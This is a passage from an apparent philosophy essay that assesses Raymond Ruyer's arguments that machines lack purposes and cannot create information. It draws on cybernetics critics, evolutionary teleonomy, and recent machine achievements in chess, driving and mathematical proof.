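Ruyer calls these fears "entirely childish" because "something transcendent, in man and beyond man, will always frame his industrial machines". As long as the car relies on a programme or a guidebook, people still supply the standard, although the progression looks smooth because each stage gives the car another task. A car that judged scenery for itself would have to supply its own standard, and Ruyer thinks no improvement in steering would enable it to do that.

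Whether Ruyer was right to treat the last stage as absurd depends largely on what "determine which are scenic" means. Woodward points out that a car could use image recognition and a set of aesthetic criteria to pick out roads its passengers would enjoy. If sorting roads this way is enough, Ruyer was wrong. Woodward therefore takes him to be making the stronger claim that no car will ever go for a drive because it enjoys the view. That claim is easier to defend but less reassuring, because a car could take people where they don't want to go without enjoying anything, and it isn't childish to fear that.

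### Auxiliaries

Woodward explains that, for Ruyer, machines can only be auxiliaries of consciousness. People set a purpose, the machine helps them achieve it, and people can appreciate the result. Human intentions come at both the beginning and the end of the process.

Ruyer used the same word for parts of the body. In another passage from 1964 that Claparède-Petitpierre quotes, he describes a real human being as very nearly a "mixed automaton", made up of a conscious network in the brain and "machines auxiliaires" (auxiliary machines). Bone and fat cells, for example, have only a passive role. The word therefore doesn't imply that machines are crude or unimportant, since people need their skeletons.

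This explains how he could welcome cybernetics and attack it in the same book. He distinguished "ambitious" cybernetics, which turns the study of control into a theory of what life and mind are, from "effective" cybernetics, which he described, in translation, as "pure technics stripped of its pretensions". He called effective cybernetics an "auxiliary of life and conscious intention", and rejected ambitious cybernetics because it treats the auxiliary as the whole. He also thought the failures of mechanical models could be useful to philosophers. In a 1952 article that Gagnon quotes, he says the limitations of these models can point the way to more precise definitions of consciousness.

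He also had practical hopes for the effective kind. Libraries already held far more information than an unaided brain could carry, and he expected the new machines to relieve the brain as powered machines had begun to relieve the muscles. He thought they would free people from everything "slavish" in the work of surveillance and control, as quoted by footnotes2plato.

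## How well does the argument stand up to critics and to later machines?

In 1961 Ruyer wrote that everyone knows feedback "simulates" teleology, and asked whether the likeness is "an isomorphism or a caricature". An isomorphism would match real purpose part for part, while a caricature would copy only a few striking features. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, quotes the remark and lists Ruyer with several other European philosophers who attacked cybernetics in those years. Most critics of the 1943 account argued against it without using Ruyer's ideals, so he may not have needed them either.

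### Doing without ideals

The American philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the account in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, which also printed a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener and Taylor's rejoinder. Some of his objections are small. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, for example, Taylor (1950) points out that a still object would count as behaving, by the 1943 definition, if the things around it moved.

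His objections about goals are more fundamental. Rosenblueth and colleagues had said that some signals from the goal must reach the object at some time. But King Arthur's knights searched for the Holy Grail, which couldn't have sent them any signals if it didn't exist. A young organism grows towards an adult form that doesn't exist yet. Nahas reports that Taylor thought even the torpedo's goal should be the destruction of the ship, which hasn't happened yet, rather than the ship itself.

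A defender of feedback can answer by looking inside the system. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with the setting on its dial, not with the warm room it will produce, and perhaps the knights likewise compared what they found with an idea of the Grail. This is a good answer, but it abandons the behaviouristic method of the 1943 paper.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was little in their 1943 paper to which Taylor did not "emphatically object". They also changed their classification. In 1943 only active behaviour could be purposeful, and a roulette wheel was their example of a machine with no purpose. Nahas notes that they now allowed passive behaviour to be purposeful too, and their examples included a compass and a weighted roulette wheel. This is consistent, because both tend towards a final condition, but it makes tending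 towards a final condition a very weak requirement for purpose. By Ruyer's standards, a compass needle that points north has only reached an equilibrium.

They also complained that Taylor hadn't said what he thought purpose was. He admitted that this was fair, and in his rejoinder he explained purpose in terms of an agent's desires and beliefs. The knights want the Grail and believe that riding out will help them find it, while a torpedo has no desires or beliefs. Ruyer could reply that to believe something is to take it as true, and that truth is a value, so Taylor's account relies on ideals after all. That reply is reasonable for knights, but someone could accept it and still see no reason to think that an ideal guides the growth of a liver.

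The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas came closer to Ruyer's view. In a 1953 critique, he distinguished serving a purpose from having one. In Nahas's account, Jonas considers a pilot steering a ship. The purpose belongs to the pilot, however many instruments he uses. If a servomechanism replaces him, cyberneticians have to say that the purpose now belongs to the sensors, the rudder and the connections between them. Jonas objected that holding a course is always a means to some further end. A pilot who merely follows orders is acting as a robot, but then the commander's purpose still has to be explained. As in Ruyer's regress, the series must stop somewhere, and Jonas stopped it at "the ends by which we live".

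For Jonas, those ends begin with need. An animal has to keep feeding and breathing to exist, so what happens to it matters to it. A torpedo, by contrast, can lie in a warehouse for ten years and still be a torpedo. Nahas makes a related point about Ashby, who built the homeostat. Ashby said that an organism's basic task is to stay alive, then compared this to keeping the readings on a ship's dials within limits, though the ship's existence doesn't depend on its dials in that way.

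None of this requires anything outside space and time. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) combined Jonas's view with the theory of autopoiesis, which describes a living thing as a system that keeps producing the parts that produce it. Kant thought that people must judge organisms as if they had purposes but could never know that they do. Weber and Varela concluded that biology could now treat those purposes as real.

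A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but few people think that anything matters to a candle flame. To tell an animal from a flame, Jonas relied partly on his own experience of being alive and wanting things, which he extended to other organisms. He admitted that scientists would regard this as "high treason". Ruyer similarly reasoned from his own visual field to the embryo. Jonas avoids Ruyer's trans-spatial themes, but he still has to reason from human experience to the rest of life.

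Ruyer's account has an advantage in explaining aims that don't come from needs. A violinist who grows tired of her tone may try to improve it, though she doesn't have to in order to live. But Jonas's argument from needs or Taylor's from desires is enough reason to deny that torpedoes have purposes of their own.

### Can natural selection set a norm?

In his regress argument, Ruyer also assumes that only an ideal can end the series of machines that set one another's norms. Evolutionary biologists proposed another way to end it. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for goal-directedness in living things, and Ernst Mayr later defined it as the goal-directedness a process has because of "the operation of a program".

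Nahas's account shows how much Mayr and Ruyer agreed about thermostats. Mayr called feedback devices "only executive mechanisms", because they carry out a goal but never determine it. People determine a thermostat's goal, while in an organism, he said, the genetic programme determines it, and natural selection produced that programme. Because the genes exist before the growth they direct, no future state has to act on the present.

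Natural selection could set a body temperature without anyone choosing it. Suppose 1% of a population inherits a temperature that gives them 10% more surviving offspring than the others in each generation. After 100 generations, the ratio of their descendants to everyone else is (1/99) × 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 139 to 1, so more than 99% of the population has that temperature.

Ruyer's objection was an old one. According to Gagnon, critics of Darwin had long said that selection explains only the elimination of badly adapted forms, not the invention of good ones, and Ruyer took this up. It is true that a setting must exist before it can spread. But elimination also affects what can arise next. Someone who throws ten dice together will need about 60 million throws, on average, to get ten sixes. If they keep every six and throw only the other dice again, they will need about 17 rounds. Each throw is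 as blind as before. (The comparison holds only if every intermediate stage is worth keeping, which biologists have to establish case by case.)

The dice example has an obvious weakness because somebody decided to keep the sixes. Nahas thinks that accounts of teleonomy have the same weakness. Darwin imagined a "selecting demon" in his private notes, and in 1993 Pittendrigh called the genome a computer program and "Darwin's Demon" its programmer. A program gets its purpose from whoever writes it, so if there is no demon, the comparison leaves the organism's purpose without a source.

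The best reply drops the demon and the program. In nature no one has a rule for what to keep; some variants leave descendants and others don't. In this modest sense, a body stuck at 34 °C has gone wrong, because its temperature control no longer has the effect that made it spread. Many philosophers of biology think that no further norm is needed. Ruyer would say that this only describes which settings survived, and that surviving doesn't make a setting good.

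Ruyer's argument is stronger for truth than for temperature. An animal that takes every rustle for a predator will usually be wrong, but it may live longer than one that waits to be sure, so natural selection can favour a false belief. A person can notice that the belief is false and give it up, even if doing so puts them at a disadvantage. A Darwinian can explain how people got this ability, but will find it harder to explain in the same way why they ought to give the belief up.

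Matthew Segall, a philosopher who writes the blog footnotes2plato, goes further on behalf of Ruyer and Whitehead, arguing that selection can sort only among variants that already strive, so it "can prune but it cannot produce" their aims. But selection requires only copying, variation and unequal survival. In the 1960s the American biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in test tubes with the enzyme that copies it, and the strands that copied fastest came to outnumber the rest. Ruyer counted molecules as true forms, so he could say that these strands were already active in some purposeful way. But that answer would mean no experiment could show selection working on anything without a purpose.

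Ruyer's distrust of the idea of a genetic programme holds up better. He compared the programme to "a book that everyone swears is extremely interesting" but that nobody could ever read. Biologists can now read much of it, including which protein a given gene specifies. But nobody can work out the shape of an unknown animal from its DNA alone, and Nahas argues that the evidence has not supported Mayr's picture of genes as the controllers of everything else. Biologists still have to fill that gap by studying whole cells and embryos, and it is not yet a reason to invoke a theme.

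### Would a manufactured body have purposes?

Ruyer's early work suggests that his argument does not rule out purpose in everything people make, though it can look that way. Gagnon reports that in articles of the 1930s and 1940s Ruyer insisted that if someone could do the impossible and reproduce all the bonds that hold a human body together, they would also have reproduced its consciousness. Laurent Meslet, another Ruyer scholar, maintains that Ruyer never gave up this view.

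If Meslet is right, Ruyer judged a body by how it holds together, not by whether it came from a laboratory. A computer simulation of a brain would presumably fail this test, because it reproduces what brain cells do to one another but not the bonds within and between them. Segall uses Ruyer in this way against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role in a system and could therefore exist in either neurons or transistors. A living cell assembled from bottled chemicals might pass, since its molecules would bind to one another as they do in any other cell.

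This weakens one part of the case against machines. Suppose a company builds a living bacterium to digest spilled oil. The bacterium serves the company's purpose, but on Ruyer's view it also has its own life to maintain. Likewise, parents may have a child partly so that someone will inherit the farm. Because something can serve a borrowed purpose and also have purposes of its own, showing that engineers chose a torpedo's target doesn't show that the torpedo has none of its own. To show that, Ruyer also needs his claim that each part of the torpedo acts only on the parts next to it.

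The early view also makes it less clear what themes contribute. If copying every bond is enough, nobody has to add a theme to the finished body. Gagnon explains that, on Meslet's reading, Ruyer wasn't constructing a second world to account for this one. That makes the theory less extravagant, but Ruyer must then say which physical arrangements have the right kind of bond. A chip is made of atoms, which he considered true forms, but he would have to call the chip itself an aggregate. He offers no measurement that could settle whether he is right.

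### Chess, translation and taxis

Some of Ruyer's claims about machines are much easier to check. Woodward noted in 2023 that Ruyer found it hard to imagine machines succeeding at crosswords, translation and chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a program called Dr.Fill came first in the main American crossword tournament in 2021. Machine translation is now routine. According to Gagnon, Ruyer also thought that no automaton could replace a person in recognising a tree as an oak or a poplar. Phone apps now do this from a photograph.

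These mistakes matter to the theory. Ruyer believed that people grasp a sentence or a tree as a whole, and that machines, which work from neighbour to neighbour, cannot. Either chess programs have absolute survey, which he would deny, or winning at chess doesn't require it. The second answer is more plausible, but each such concession reduces how much of what people can do is left for absolute survey to explain.

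Driverless cars have also improved so much that Ruyer's button marked "maximum speed according to the circumstances" is no longer hard to conceive. In 2023 Woodward could still imagine Ruyer in a Tesla, disappointed but not surprised to learn that he had to keep his hands on the wheel. Woodward cited 9.1 accidents per million miles for self-driving cars, against 4.1 for cars with human drivers, and mentioned twenty Cruise taxis that had gathered for no apparent reason at a San Francisco junction. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, but by 2025 Cruise's rival Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat.

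Woodward's main defence of Ruyer, that the cars still don't want to go anywhere, doesn't depend on the state of the technology. Woodward suggests that a Tesla that took itself out just for fun would impress Ruyer. But an engineer could program a car to seek out roads it hadn't driven before, and an observer couldn't tell whether it was enjoying itself. Ruyer could fairly say that the car was only carrying out its program. The test therefore depends on knowing why the car went out, which is what the two sides disagree about.

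Woodward also says that it seems absurd to think machines could really want anything, "at least for now". Ruyer made no such reservation.

### Can a machine create information?

Ruyer's second argument, which he called the principle of the conservation of information, was that a computer's output never contains more information than its input. footnotes2plato quotes him as saying that a computer can no more create information freely "than a simple machine can freely create work". A lever, for example, makes a stone easier to lift, but somebody still has to supply the work.

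In one sense this is a theorem. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, measured information by how many possibilities a message rules out. If there are N equally likely messages, each carries log₂ N bits. Suppose that someone types a whole number from 1 to 8 into a machine, with each equally likely. The input carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the machine squares the number, there are still eight possible results, and the output carries 3 bits. If it reports only whether the number was odd, the output carries 1 bit. It could print a thousand pages about the number without exceeding 3 bits, as long as the same number always produced the same pages. In general,

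H(output) ≤ H(input)

where H is the average information in bits, for any machine that always responds to the same input in the same way.

A machine can exceed this limit by tossing coins, since each toss adds a bit. Ruyer answered that noise is not a message. Static on a telephone line, he said, will not turn into speech before it reaches the other end, just as a boat will not cross the sea because water molecules happen to strike its stern harder than its bow. This is sensible, but Ruyer must now mean something else by "information", since by Shannon's measure pure noise carries as much information as possible. Gagnon confirms that he did, and that Ruyer thought a communication system was useless without a conscious mind at its ends. The theorem is about signals, so it doesn't support the claim that machines can't originate meaning.

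The theorem also applies to people. A mathematical proof draws out what its axioms already imply, so in this sense even the best mathematician adds nothing to them. People still learn a great deal from proofs, because they couldn't see the consequences beforehand. If revealing those consequences counts as creating something, the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from doing it too.

Segall applies Ruyer's principle to large language models, which he calls magnificent relays for meanings that people put into their training text. He grants that they produce combinations absent from that text, but says that "novelty of pattern is not origination of meaning". He adds that a model deteriorates when it trains on its own output, as one would expect if it could only use up meaning that came from elsewhere. A model can deteriorate this way when nothing sorts good output from bad. But in 2017 Google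 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, using the rules and the results of its own games but no human games.

Mathematics provides a harder case for Segall. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so an efficient way to do it would also solve a huge range of problems that have no known efficient method. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. By her account, the proof contained an idea that was new even to experts, whereas a telephone can deliver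 only a message that someone has put into it.

Segall could answer that the construction was only a pattern until mathematicians understood it. But Lean can check the proof without understanding anything, and the proof would be just as valid if nobody read it. He could also say that only a conscious being can originate meaning, whatever a machine produces. No proof could refute that, but then the conservation of information adds nothing to the claim that machines aren't conscious, and that claim needs its own argument.

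The new proof does little to weaken Ruyer's point about framing. People posed the conjecture and cared whether it was true, and people wrote the rules Lean uses to check proofs. A machine's success at a task can refute a prediction that it would fail, or a theory that the task requires absolute survey, but it can't show whether the success matters to the machine. For the same reason, early computers' failure at chess was never evidence that they had no purposes.
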